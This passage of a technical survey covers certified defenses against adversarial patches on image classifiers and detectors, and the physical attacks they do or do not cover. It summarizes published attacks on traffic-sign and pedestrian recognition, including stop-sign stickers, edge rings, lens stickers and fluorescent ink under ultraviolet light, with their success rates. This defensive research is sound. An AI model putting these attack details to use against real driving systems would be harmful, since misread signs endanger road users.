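The classifier is a BagNet whose features each depend on 33 × 33 pixels. DetectorGuard slides a window of 8 × 8 features across the picture, classifies each window as one of the object classes or as background, and adds the scores to every position in the window. It marks positions with a high enough score for any object class, then erases all marks inside the ordinary detector's boxes. If the remaining marks form a dense cluster, it gives a warning. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes unchanged.

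The proof works because the classifier replaces every negative score with zero, so the most a patch can do to hide an object is reduce the scores it can affect to zero. For each possible patch location, the certifier sets those scores to zero and checks whether a cluster of marks remains inside the object's true box. If one remains for every location, the attacker cannot hide the object, because either one of the detector's boxes overlaps it or the cluster stays and triggers the warning.

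A warning counts as a success here, as it does in the certified detection that Zhou and colleagues studied for classifiers. The guarantee also does not depend on labels, so a box labeled "car" over a pedestrian satisfies it.

DetectorGuard barely affects performance on clean pictures. With YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, average precision (precision averaged over levels of recall) fell from 92.9% to 92.4%. False warnings occurred on 4.0% of clean pictures. By comparison, Xiang and Mittal note that median smoothing, a certified defense against norm-bounded changes, lowers a detector's clean performance by more than 10% on the larger COCO dataset.

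Certified recall was low, however. When Xiang and Mittal replaced YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean pictures, DetectorGuard still certified only 28.6% of VOC objects, even against patches far from the object. The BagNet classifier is therefore the weak part, because it misses many objects once the certifier removes the scores a patch could affect.

### ObjectSeeker: hiding half the picture

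*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) drops the classifier and relies on masks and an ordinary detector. Unlike PatchCleanser, it does not need a maximum patch size to choose its masks. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and runs the detector twice for each line, once with each side masked, which makes 120 masked pictures. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two masks covers the patch completely, whatever the patch's size or shape.

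Many of these runs detect the same object or different parts of it. To remove the duplicates, ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the unmasked picture. It deletes a box from a masked picture if a box with the same label from the unmasked picture covers more than 60% of it. It then merges similar leftover boxes into larger ones and returns them with the boxes from the unmasked picture.

An attacker might try to exploit the deletion step. The patch is visible in the unmasked picture, so the attacker may be able to create a box there that deletes a good one. The proof limits the damage. Let b be a box that the detector finds when a mask covers the patch, and g the object's true box. Any box that deletes b must have an IoA with g of more than

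(0.6 × area of b − area of b outside g) / (area of g).

Suppose the person's box again measures 100 × 200 pixels, and a mask leaves only the right side of the body visible. The detector reports a box of 50 × 200 pixels, with 40 columns on the person and 10 beyond. Another box can delete this one only if it covers more than 6,000 of its 10,000 pixels. At most 2,000 of those lie outside the person's box, so more than 4,000 lie inside it, which is over 20% of its area. Merging can only enlarge a box. The output therefore always includes a "person" box that covers over 20% of the person, and the certificate holds for any T up to 0.2. The certifier has to find such a box for every possible patch location.

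Like PatchCleanser's test, this check works only on clean, labeled pictures.

### How much depends on where the patch is

A patch can hide an object without touching it, as the digital patch did when it made YOLO miss objects elsewhere in the picture. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculated certified recall for three sets of patch locations. A patch is "far" if it is more than 10% of the picture's width and height away from the object, "on the object" if any part of it lies inside the object's box, and "near" otherwise. The table gives their results for a square patch covering 1% of the picture, with T = 0 and YOLOR as the ordinary detector. KITTI contains photographs taken from a car, with boxes marking vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

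| Dataset | Defense | Patch far away | Patch near | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |

Xiang and colleagues set the detector to find 80% of the objects in VOC and KITTI and 60% in COCO when there was no attack. The 82.3% can exceed 80% because the clean test has the stricter requirement of an IoU above 0.5. ObjectSeeker does better in every case, even though its certificates also cover the label.

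On the driving pictures, ObjectSeeker's certified recall falls from 82.3% to 10.3% when the patch may lie on the object. The last column, which covers this case, also gives the certified recall against a patch anywhere in the picture, because the attacker would choose the worst place. It is the relevant column for printed shirts and stickers on stop signs, since both sit on the object, though a shirt may not fit the patch threat model.

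Small objects explain part of the drop in certified recall, since a patch can cover them completely. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch, compared with only 9.7% in VOC. But certified recall still falls by more than two thirds in VOC. The shape of the masks probably accounts for much of the rest. If the patch lies in the middle of an object, any mask that covers the patch also hides everything on one side of it, so less than half the object remains visible.

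Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the picture, or stretching it into a strip 16 times as long as it was wide, hardly changed certified recall in VOC for far and near patches, which do not touch the object. To handle two patches, each covering 0.5% of the picture, ObjectSeeker has to combine its masks in pairs. Certified recall on 200 VOC pictures was then 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for near ones and 5.1% for patches on the object. These figures are estimates, because the researchers checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of locations.

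Stricter overlap rules lower certified recall further. Averaged over different values of T, it was 34.5% on VOC for far patches and 4.35% for patches on the object. Another version of ObjectSeeker certified 48.3% of VOC objects with a guaranteed IoU above 0.5, and so a reasonably accurate box, but only against far patches.

Running the detector 121 times per picture is slow. With smaller pictures, eight GPUs, and 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, ObjectSeeker took 40 milliseconds per picture, fast enough for 25 frames per second. Certified recall against far patches was still 58.4%.

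### False detections

Neither certificate covers appearing attacks. ObjectSeeker always returns the boxes detected in the unmasked picture, including any that the patch created. DetectorGuard also keeps boxes that its classifier does not support, because the classifier misses many real objects.

Xiang and Mittal suggest reclassifying the contents of each box with a robust classifier and dropping the boxes it labels "background". They offer no proof for this step. If the patch fills most of a box, the classifier may still label the contents as an object.

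Certified recall therefore has to be read together with precision. A system that put a box of every class around every picture would be useless, but it would have a certified recall of 100% under the IoA rule. ObjectSeeker reduced average precision on clean VOC pictures only from 94.3% to 92.9%, but nothing limits the number of false boxes it can produce under attack.

### Several labels without boxes

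A multi-label classifier lists the kinds of object in a picture without locating them. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each kind as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a dog?", and applies double masking to each. The answer for "dog" is certified if it is correct under every pair of masks. A single run of the classifier on a masked picture produces the answers for all the labels, so the extra labels add little computation.

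PatchDEMUX also bounds false positives. Each certified label that is present in the picture is a guaranteed true positive. The certifier assumes that the attacker can remove every other label that is present, and can add every absent label whose "no" it could not certify. This gives

certified precision = guaranteed true positives / (guaranteed true positives + possible false positives),

certified recall = guaranteed true positives / (guaranteed true positives + possible false negatives).

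These bounds are too pessimistic if there is only one patch. Suppose a picture shows a dog, a bicycle and people. A patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle from the classifier, and a patch near the top could hide the people. If each label is checked separately, none can be certified. But one patch cannot be in both places, so at least one of the three labels survives and certified recall is one third. PatchDEMUX records the locations where a patch could hide each label, then looks for the location where it could hide the most labels.

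Jacob and colleagues tested a vision transformer on about 41,000 COCO pictures with 80 possible labels, against patches covering 2% of the picture. Raising the classifier's confidence threshold gives higher precision and lower recall, so they report certified precision at several levels of certified recall:

| Certified recall | Certified precision, labels checked separately | Certified precision, one patch location for all labels |
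|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| 75% | 22.7% | 26.4% |

At the middle setting, the classifier is guaranteed to find at least half of the labels, and at least 56% of the labels it outputs are correct, whatever the patch shows. Average precision on clean images fell from 91.1% to 85.3%, a larger loss than for the two detector defenses. Jacob and colleagues think small objects limit the certified figures because the masks often hide these objects.

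Researchers have also proposed patch certificates for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. Jacob and colleagues point out that robustness is harder to define for segmentation models and detectors than for models that output a single label.

### Uncertified defenses for detectors

Most defenses for detectors try to find the patch and remove it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine of them with DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker on pictures of people. The table shows the average precision for people that some of these defenses achieved under one patch attack, T-SEA.

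| Defense | Certified | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.2% | 43.7% |
| NutNet | No | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| NAPGuard | No | 87.4% | 85.9% |
| PAD | No | 86.6% | 84.7% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | No | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| SAC | No | 61.9% | 67.4% |
| ObjectSeeker | Yes | 69.2% | 71.5% |
| DetectorGuard | Yes | 68.5% | 70.6% |

The best uncertified defenses are 13 to 19 percentage points ahead of the certified ones. Part of this gap may arise because the measure requires an IoU above 0.5, while ObjectSeeker guarantees only some overlap. More importantly, the attack did not take the defenses into account. All the percentages were measured against one attack, so none is a guarantee, even for the two certified defenses.

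Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the uncertified defenses and found that the attacks could substantially bypass them. SAC, which locates the patch with a segmentation network, was easy to defeat. The attacker only had to make the patch smoother to get past Local Gradient Smoothing. NutNet was the best defense overall against ordinary attacks, but it was more vulnerable to adaptive ones than DIFFender, whose random diffusion model makes an attack harder to optimize.

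PAD remained largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients difficult to compute. This is weak evidence of lasting robustness, because the Digital Watermarking filter had no usable gradient either and Chiang and colleagues still broke it. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, and it did worse than many other defenses on photographs of printed patches because it often mistook people for patches.

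How well uncertified defenses work also depends on the patches they were trained on. With SAC, average precision against AdvCloak, a clothing pattern, was 4.2%. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a wide range of other patches, average precision rose to 71.3%. The same retraining raised average precision with another defense, Adyolo, only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

A change of scene alone can weaken these defenses. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution driving images, where people and patches appear small. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes masked buildings behind pedestrians instead. NAPGuard's average precision at locating patches was half its value on the INRIA pedestrian images.

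## Which physical attacks a patch certificate covers

Most patch certificates assume that the attacker changes only the pixels inside one square region of known maximum size. A real attack may not meet these assumptions. Most papers report results for a patch covering 2% of the picture's area, which spans about one seventh of its width and height. Even when an attack meets the assumptions, many pictures have no certificate.

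### Fitting an attack into a square

As Chiang and colleagues point out, a certificate for a square patch covers every shape that fits inside that square. An attack's height and width therefore matter more than its area. If the certified square covers 2% of the picture, both must be at most one seventh of the picture's side.

The certificate holds for any colors inside the square, so it also covers folds, glare and printing errors. The sticker's angle matters because the certified square is upright. A square sticker turned by 45 degrees needs an upright square of twice its area. Blur can spread the sticker's colors a pixel or two past its edge, so the defender should certify a square slightly larger than the sticker.

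Eykholt and colleagues put separate black and white stickers on a stop sign 76 cm high but did not report their sizes. Suppose an attacker uses two horizontal strips of 20 × 5 cm, one near the top and one near the bottom, with 50 cm between their outer edges. In a picture cropped tightly to the sign, the strips cover 3.5% of the area, while the smallest square that contains both is 50 cm wide and covers 43%.

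The eyeglass frames in Wu and colleagues' tests covered 6.5% of the picture, so they could not fit into a square covering 2% of it, even as a solid block. If the frames span 60% of the picture's width, the smallest square that encloses them covers 36% of the picture.

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed only a thin ring along a sign's outline, where a driver is less likely to notice it. The ring's width was 4% of the picture's side, and it covered less than 10% of the pixels on average. On a round sign whose diameter is 80% of the picture's side, such a ring covers 9.6% of the picture, but the smallest square that contains it covers 64%.

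In digital tests, the ring's best success rates against four sign classifiers were between 80% and 92%. For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed pictures of altered signs on A4 paper, rather than attaching a ring to a real sign, and photographed them from up to 1.5 meters away. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of the photographs against the classifier it was designed for, and in 43.3% to 51.7% against the other three.

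PatchCleanser's proof would also work with ring-shaped masks, which would leave the number or symbol in the middle visible. But the defender would have to expect a ring and include masks for every size and position the ring might have.

Thys and colleagues used a printed board 40 cm wide. In front of a person 1.8 m tall, the board fits into a square covering 2% of the picture if the person takes up no more than 64% of the picture's height. A T-shirt 70 cm long fits only if the person takes up no more than 37% of the height. If the person fills the full height, the square needed to enclose the board covers 4.9% of the picture, and the one for the T-shirt covers 15%.

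Athalye and colleagues changed the whole visible surface of their 3D-printed turtle. If the turtle fills a quarter of the picture, the certified square must cover at least that much. A square that large could hide the turtle completely or replace it with a photograph of a rifle, and then "turtle" would no longer be the right label. To be certified against patches of this size, a classifier would have to recognize the object from its background, which is a different task from resisting a misleading texture.

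| Attack | Share of the picture changed | Smallest enclosing square |
|---|---|---|
| Certified limit | 2% | 2% |
| Two strips on a tightly cropped stop sign | 3.5% | 43% |
| Eyeglass frames spanning 60% of the width | 6.5% | 36% |
| Edge ring on a round sign | 9.6% | 64% |
| T-shirt, person filling the height | About 11% | 15% |
| 3D-printed object | 25% | At least 25% |

### Distance and cropping

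A certificate covers patches up to a certain share of the picture, while a sticker has a fixed size in centimeters. The Eykholt team attacked sign classifiers that received pictures cropped to the sign. In a tight crop of a 76 cm stop sign, the 2% limit corresponds to a square 10.9 cm wide. This limit is the same at every distance, because resizing the crop cancels the change in scale. If the sign fills 80% of the crop's width, the limit rises to 13.6 cm.

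If the classifier receives the whole scene, the sticker takes up more of the picture as the camera approaches. Consider a square picture from a camera with a 60-degree field of view. At distance d, the picture spans 2d × tan 30°, or about 1.155d. A region of width w therefore passes the 2% limit at

d = 7w / 1.155 ≈ 6.1w.

A 10 cm sticker stays within the limit when the camera is more than 61 cm away. The table shows how much of the picture the enclosing squares cover at distances used in the Eykholt team's laboratory tests.

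| What the classifier receives | 10 cm sticker | Two strips (50 cm square) | Whole sign (76 cm square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, 40 feet | 0.005% | 0.13% | 0.29% |
| Whole scene, 20 feet | 0.02% | 0.50% | 1.2% |
| Whole scene, 10 feet | 0.08% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Whole scene, 5 feet | 0.32% | 8.1% | 19% |
| Tight crop, any distance | 1.7% | 43% | 100% |

A 2% certificate covers the two strips beyond 3.0 meters and the whole sign beyond 4.6 meters. This coverage is of limited use, because beyond 4.6 meters the certified square can hide the entire sign, and the classifier would have to recognize a stop sign with none of it visible.

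A certificate is useful only if its square is larger than the attack and smaller than the object. For the two strips and this camera, that is possible only at distances between 3.0 and 4.6 meters. A car at 20 miles per hour covers this stretch in less than a fifth of a second.

Cropping the image to the sign keeps the sticker's share of the picture constant, so patch certificates suit cropped images better. But the car's software must first detect the sign, and certificates for detectors have low certified recall when the patch may lie on the object.

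### Larger patches and other shapes

A defender can choose a larger square or allow for other shapes, but fewer pictures then receive a certificate. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from 62.1% for a square covering 2% of the image to 46.1% for one covering 8% and 20.5% for one covering 25%.

Xiang and colleagues covered every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture with six mask shapes, which follow from a short calculation. One percent of the picture is about 502 pixels, so a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide and fits into a 12 × 83 region. Five other regions, from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5, cover the remaining heights. The certificate covers long strips of tape only if they are very thin. Each strip in the stop-sign example takes up 1.7% of the crop, which is more than the 1% limit.

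### Several patches

PatchGuard (Xiang et al.) suggests treating several patches as one larger region that contains them all. This works for stickers placed close together, but the region becomes too large when they are far apart. The problem is then closer to an L0 attack, in which the changed pixels may be anywhere.

PatchCleanser instead covers each patch with its own mask. With 36 masks, a certificate against two patches requires 66,711 masked pictures, compared with 666 for one patch. Its certified accuracy is 45.8% against two square patches that each cover 1% of the picture. On a tightly cropped stop sign, each sticker would have to fit in a square about 7.5 cm wide.

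*Filtered-ViT* reports higher percentages for even more patches. It adds a filter before structured ablation, in which a classifier votes on many small parts of the picture. The filter is meant to suppress patches by replacing each pixel with a weighted median of the colors around it. The table compares this method with the transformer-based ablation of Salman and colleagues, as tested in the *Filtered-ViT* paper.

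| Patches | *Filtered-ViT*, "robust accuracy" | Salman and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% |
| Two of 1% | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| Three of 1% | 48.4% | 39.9% |
| Four of 1% | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| One of 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% |

The paper places the patches only in the corners of the picture, so these percentages are not certified accuracies for patches at arbitrary positions. The paper's formula for the required lead accounts for the votes that one patch can affect.

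Whether a certificate can cover four patches depends on their positions. With bands 19 columns wide, a 22-pixel patch touches 40 of the 224 votes. Four patches spread across the picture can touch 160, more than half, so even a unanimous vote could not be certified. If the patches are in the four corners, they touch only 62 votes, because the two on the left share the same columns, as do the two on the right, and the bands wrap around from one edge to the other.

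The filter causes another problem for a proof because it mixes neighboring pixels, so a patch can influence pixels outside its own borders. It can also give more weight to pixels that an attention map marks as important. If a network computes this map from the whole picture, a patch may influence every pixel and therefore every vote.

It is also puzzling that clean accuracy falls from 85.1% to 79.8% as the number of patches rises from one to four, since clean pictures contain no patches.

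### Unknown patch size

A defender who does not know the patch size can assume the largest plausible size, since a certificate for a large square also covers smaller squares.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, try to estimate the patch size from the attacked picture instead. Their method starts with masks that cover at least a quarter of the picture and runs double masking. If a mask covers the whole patch, adding a second mask should not change the label. The method repeats this test with smaller and smaller masks until none passes, then takes the previous mask size as its estimate and uses PatchCleanser with that size.

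The estimates are always too large, which is safe but expensive. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, the results were:

| True patch width | Certified accuracy, size known | Estimated width | Certified accuracy, size estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 57.9% | 51 | 53.3% |
| 50 pixels | 53.2% | 85 | 31.9% |
| 70 pixels | 43.4% | 107 | 22.9% |
| 90 pixels | 31.7% | 131 | 15.6% |
| 110 pixels | 22.0% | 141 | 9.6% |

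The proof assumes that the patch covers at most a quarter of the picture and fools the classifier whenever any of its pixels is visible. A real attacker can break the second assumption by designing a large patch that stops working when a small mask covers its center. The search would then continue to masks smaller than the patch and underestimate its size.

The method also depends on its first step, in which the largest masks must recover the correct label. If they are certain to do so for every patch covering up to a quarter of the picture, the picture already has a PatchCleanser certificate for all those sizes, and there is no need to estimate the patch size. For other pictures, the search may start from a wrong label. It is therefore sounder to assume a large patch from the beginning.

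### Stickers on the lens

An attacker with access to the camera can change the picture without touching the object. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a transparent sheet with small printed dots over a lens. The lens cannot focus on something so close, so each dot appears as a large, blurry, translucent spot. They model its effect on a pixel x as

x′ = (1 − α)x + αγ, with α = α_max exp(−(D²/r²)^β).

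Here γ is the dot's color and D is the pixel's distance from the dot's center. The radius r and the exponent β determine how the dot fades.

In one of the paper's illustrations, α_max is 0.3, r is 40 pixels and β is 1. The dot's color makes up 30% of the mixture at the center, 11% at 40 pixels from the center and 0.5% at 80 pixels. The dot is therefore about 160 pixels wide, and its enclosing square covers half of a 224 × 224 image. If the dot's color differs by 0.5 from everything beneath it, the change has an L2 norm of about 13, so current norm certificates do not cover it either.

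To make the attack work with a real sticker, Li and colleagues photographed scenes with and without single printed dots and fitted the formula to the difference. They then searched for the best positions and colors for up to ten dots. Each sticker targets one kind of object, such as a keyboard, and has to work from many angles. In five tests with real stickers, the classifier returned the chosen wrong label in about half the video frames on average, and its accuracy fell to 27%. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *ITPATCH* that attackers rarely have direct access to a vehicle's camera.

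### Projected light and shadows

Attackers can also change a sign's appearance with projectors, laser beams or an obstacle that casts a shadow. These attacks leave no trace once the light or obstacle is gone, but Ji and colleagues note that the attacks need special equipment and suitable lighting.

A patch certificate covers a spot of light or shadow that stays entirely inside the certified square, because the certificate allows for any colors there. Many light attacks are too large to fit. When Ji and colleagues tested a published shadow attack on traffic signs, it changed the values in the picture by an average of 19.1 brightness steps. A patch covering 2% of the picture can produce an average change of only about 5 steps, even if it turns every value beneath it from black to white, so the shadows must usually have covered more than 2%.

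Another attack shines a laser into the camera to produce colored stripes. PatchCleanser's rectangle certificate would cover a single stripe across the whole picture if it were at most two pixels high, but not a taller stripe or several stripes.

### Fluorescent ink

Yuan and colleagues painted signs with transparent fluorescent ink that glows under an ultraviolet lamp. The sign looks normal until the attacker switches on the lamp, so the attack can target a single passing car. The certifier processes each image separately, so whether a certificate covers this attack depends on which pixels change, not on when the attacker switches on the lamp.

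In the main outdoor tests of distance and angle, the team painted a circle with a 14 cm radius on a 60 × 60 cm sign. The circle's enclosing square covers 22% of a tight crop of the sign. In a whole scene from the 60-degree camera, the square would exceed the 2% limit only when the camera is closer than 1.7 meters.

The lamp also brightens the rest of the sign. Yuan and colleagues simulate this by raising the lightness of the whole sign, and that of the inked area even more. The attack therefore breaks the assumption that pixels outside the patch stay the same. A patch certificate could still cover the ink if the defender took the brightened sign without ink as the original picture. The classifier would then have to label that picture correctly under every patch large enough to contain the inked circle.

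For the outdoor tests, a Tesla's cameras recorded the signs and a separate computer ran the recognition models on the video. The attack worked best in dim light:

| Goal of the attack | Success at 200 lux | Success at 3,000 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label (four classifiers) | 98.9–100% | 74.6–84.1% |
| Making a detector report a sign that is not there (two detectors) | 98.3–98.7% | 83.4–89.6% |
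| Hiding a real sign (two detectors) | 87.8–91.6% | 25.9–31.5% |

Yuan and colleagues also tried five defenses against the wrong-label attack, none of them a patch certificate. One, a form of image smoothing from research on randomized smoothing, the basis of most L2 certificates, changed the attack's success rate by at most 1.1 percentage points. Adversarial training did no better and reduced most models' accuracy to below 40%. The researchers suggest that cars check signs against a detailed map, since the ink cannot change the map.

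### Coverage by attack

The table compares the attacks with current norm certificates (an L2 radius of 3 or an L∞ radius of 4/255) and with a patch certificate for one 2% square. It assumes that signs fill the picture and people are 1.8 m tall. The first row is a digital attack, included for comparison.

| Attack | Norm certificate | Patch certificate | Patch assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
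| Change of one brightness step over the whole picture | Yes | No | Other pixels unchanged |
| One sticker within a 10 cm square on a stop sign | No | Yes | None |
| Printed patch next to an object | No | Up to one seventh of the picture's width and height | Maximum size, if the camera is close |
| Two separate strips on a stop sign | No | No | One region, maximum size |
| Poster over a whole sign | No | No | Maximum size |
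| Eyeglass frames | No | No | Maximum size |
| Ring around a sign's edge | No | No | Maximum size |
| 40 cm board held by a person | No | If the person fills at most 64% of the picture's height | Maximum size, if the camera is close |
| Printed T-shirt, 70 cm long | No | If the person fills at most 37% of the picture's height | Maximum size, if the camera is close |
| 3D-printed object with an altered surface | No | No | Maximum size |
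| Translucent sticker on the lens | No | No | One region, maximum size |
| Projected light or shadow | No | If all of it stays inside the square | Maximum size, other pixels unchanged |
| Fluorescent ink under an ultraviolet lamp | No | No | Maximum size, other pixels unchanged |

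## Whether pixel-norm certificates are still worth having

Current norm certificates cover none of the physical attacks considered so far, from stickers to ultraviolet lamps. Some researchers conclude that the field should study other kinds of change. Others defend norm certificates as a minimum standard and as a source of methods for harder problems.

### The case against small norms

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most work on defenses had little to do with security. They counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it by up to a fixed norm. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing example.

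Real attackers face constraints other than a pixel-norm limit. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get the video past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can draw the picture from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show anything to its face recognition system.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most photographs it is a large change in every norm.

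Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on the best norm-robust classifier of the time for handwritten digits, which was trained to withstand L∞ changes of 0.3. Altering only the background, which left the digit readable, reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the network.

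They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. This attack is more likely to succeed when a defense lowers clean accuracy. The Lipschitz network LipNeXt, for example, mislabels 59% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. The objection hardly applies to PatchCleanser, which loses very little clean accuracy.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, instead wanted designers to weight a model's error rates with and without an attacker by how often they expect an attack. In the paper's example, a norm-robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the norm-bounded attack. A sticker attack isn't norm-bounded, so it doesn't meet the second condition.

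Mangal and colleagues defend norm certificates but acknowledge that the norm ball is both too weak and too strong a threat model. It is too weak because it limits attackers who face no such limit in reality, and too strong because it lets them alter every pixel, which requires complete control of the input. They also concede that the practical impact of this research is unclear and that few companies use certified defenses. They give four reasons to continue it: norm robustness is a minimum requirement, its methods carry over to other kinds of changes, nobody can formalize similarity in general, and norm robustness brings other benefits.

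### Norm robustness as a minimum requirement

A change too small to see has no meaning for the task. Mangal and colleagues argue that if such a change alters the label, the network must have learned to rely on something irrelevant. This is a reason to distrust the network even when nobody is attacking it.

Whether security requires norm robustness depends on what the attacker can change. People who upload pictures to a website can set every pixel, so a filter for banned pictures is unsafe if tiny changes defeat it. The filter therefore needs norm robustness, though even with it the filter may fail on a cropped picture.

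A pixel-norm certificate isn't worth having for a camera pointed at a street. The face models that Wu and colleagues trained on adversarial rectangles resisted large patches but failed against faint noise over the whole picture. A model can resist stickers without resisting such noise, but its label has to survive small changes within the sticker's area, because a sticker may differ only slightly from the surface beneath it. A norm certificate guarantees this, but so does a patch certificate of the right size.

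### Certificates without a definition of similarity

A pixel norm has an exact definition, but nobody can write down exactly which pictures look alike to a person. A second network could measure similarity, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker might fool both networks at once, so a certificate that relied on the second network would be unsound.

This argument is correct, but it doesn't favor norms over other exactly defined sets. The patch threat model is just as exact, and it doesn't require the patched image to look like the original. For example, a stop sign with a bright sticker looks very different from a clean one. The certificate only requires that the patch not change the correct label, which is reasonable as long as the patch is much smaller than the object.

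Certification requires a precisely defined set of images that share a correct label. Small norm balls and small patches both define such a set, and the choice between them should depend on what the attacker can do.

### Other benefits

Mangal and colleagues cite studies that link norm robustness to better transfer learning (reusing a network for a new task), more interpretable predictions, and better detection of unfamiliar inputs. They also suggest that robustness could improve system safety. Networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the images where they are locally robust, and in work they cite on vision-controlled machines, more accurate perception gave stronger safety guarantees for the whole system.

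These are reasons to train networks for norm robustness more than to certify them. An engineer who wants better transfer learning can measure it directly, without a certified radius. The correlation between robustness and accuracy holds on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can use the Shadow Attack to produce wrong labels with large certified radii.

### What carries over to other kinds of change

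Mangal and colleagues call norm robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. They expect norm-robust models to resist some other changes as well, and they expect researchers to reuse the methods developed for norm robustness. The evidence for the second expectation is much better.

In two studies, from 2019 and 2020, better pixel-norm robustness came with better robustness to other changes. But the digit classifier that Gilmer and colleagues tested had no resistance to altered backgrounds, and norm-robust models did poorly against adversarial eyeglass frames.

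Only some certified defenses against patches derive from pixel-norm methods. Interval bounds needed only different starting limits for the pixels. Structured ablation grew out of randomized smoothing, and Salman and colleagues still place their transformer version within the smoothing framework. Double masking, which has the highest certified accuracy of the methods with a valid proof, does not draw on norm-based work.

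Norm methods have proved more useful for changes such as rotation and camera movement.

### Replacing pixels with a few parameters

Adding 0.1 to every color value of a 224 × 224 picture is a change of 38.8 in L2, about 13 times the largest radius in the first section's table of ImageNet results. But a single number, the brightness shift, describes the whole change. A certifier can bound this number instead of the pixels. If φ(x, α) is the picture x after a change with parameter α, the certificate states that

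F(φ(x, α)) = F(x) for all α in a range S.

For a rotation, α is an angle. For a camera, it is up to six numbers, three for position and three for direction. As α varies, the pictures form a curve or surface that may extend far outside any certified norm ball but contains only a tiny share of the pictures at that distance.

Smoothing can randomly change the transformation parameter α instead of adding noise to the pixels. The certifier then takes the classifier's most common prediction across the resulting images. The proof is the same as for pixels if successive changes add up, as when a shift of three pixels followed by a shift of two equals a shift of five. According to *TSS* (2021), shifts have this property if the program fills the empty margin by reflecting the picture, but not if it fills the margin with black.

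Rotation is harder because most pixels of a rotated picture fall between grid positions, so the program has to average neighboring values. Rotating a picture twice by 10 degrees averages twice and gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 20 degrees. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) bounds this error and offers three kinds of guarantee, the strictest of which holds for each individual picture.

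*TSS* brought certificates against image transformations to ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 30.4% against any rotation within 30 degrees. It also covers scaling, contrast, blur and other transformations, more than ten kinds in all. *GSmooth* (2022) extended the approach, with lower certified accuracy, to transformations such as pixelation, whose amounts don't simply add when they are applied twice. *General Lipschitz* (2023) added a numerical procedure for combinations of transformations.

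### Camera motion

Rotating a finished picture cannot show what a camera would see from another position. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, modeled the scene as densely spaced colored points in three dimensions. For each camera position, a program projects the points onto the picture and gives each pixel the color of the point nearest to the camera among those that land on it.

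The classifier then votes on 1,000 pictures from randomly shifted or turned cameras. For movements t along the three axes and a turn θ around a fixed axis, the label is safe if

√((θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels and each σ is the spread of the random motion. This is an L2 certificate with camera motion in place of pixel values. If the camera moves along one axis with σ = 10 cm and there are only two labels, a vote share of 84% is enough to certify a movement of 10 cm.

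Hu and colleagues tested certification against camera movement on 20 household objects in simulated rooms. They certified 81.7% of the pictures against movements of up to 10 cm toward or away from the object, and over 80% against turns of up to 7 degrees around the line of sight. Training made a large difference for one of the two networks, ResNet-50, whose certified accuracy was 55.8% after ordinary training and 81.7% after training on pictures from randomly moved cameras.

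The certified accuracy is also close to the true accuracy. ResNet-50 with smoothing classified 82.5% of the pictures correctly under all of 100 evenly spaced movements within the 10 cm range, so its true accuracy over the whole range is at most 82.5%. Norm certificates for large networks usually leave a much wider gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy.

These percentages apply to one direction of movement at a time, and each certificate holds with 99% confidence. The classifier also needs a complete 3D model of the scene, because it has to classify images of the object from positions where the camera has never been.

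#### Linking norm certificates into a chain

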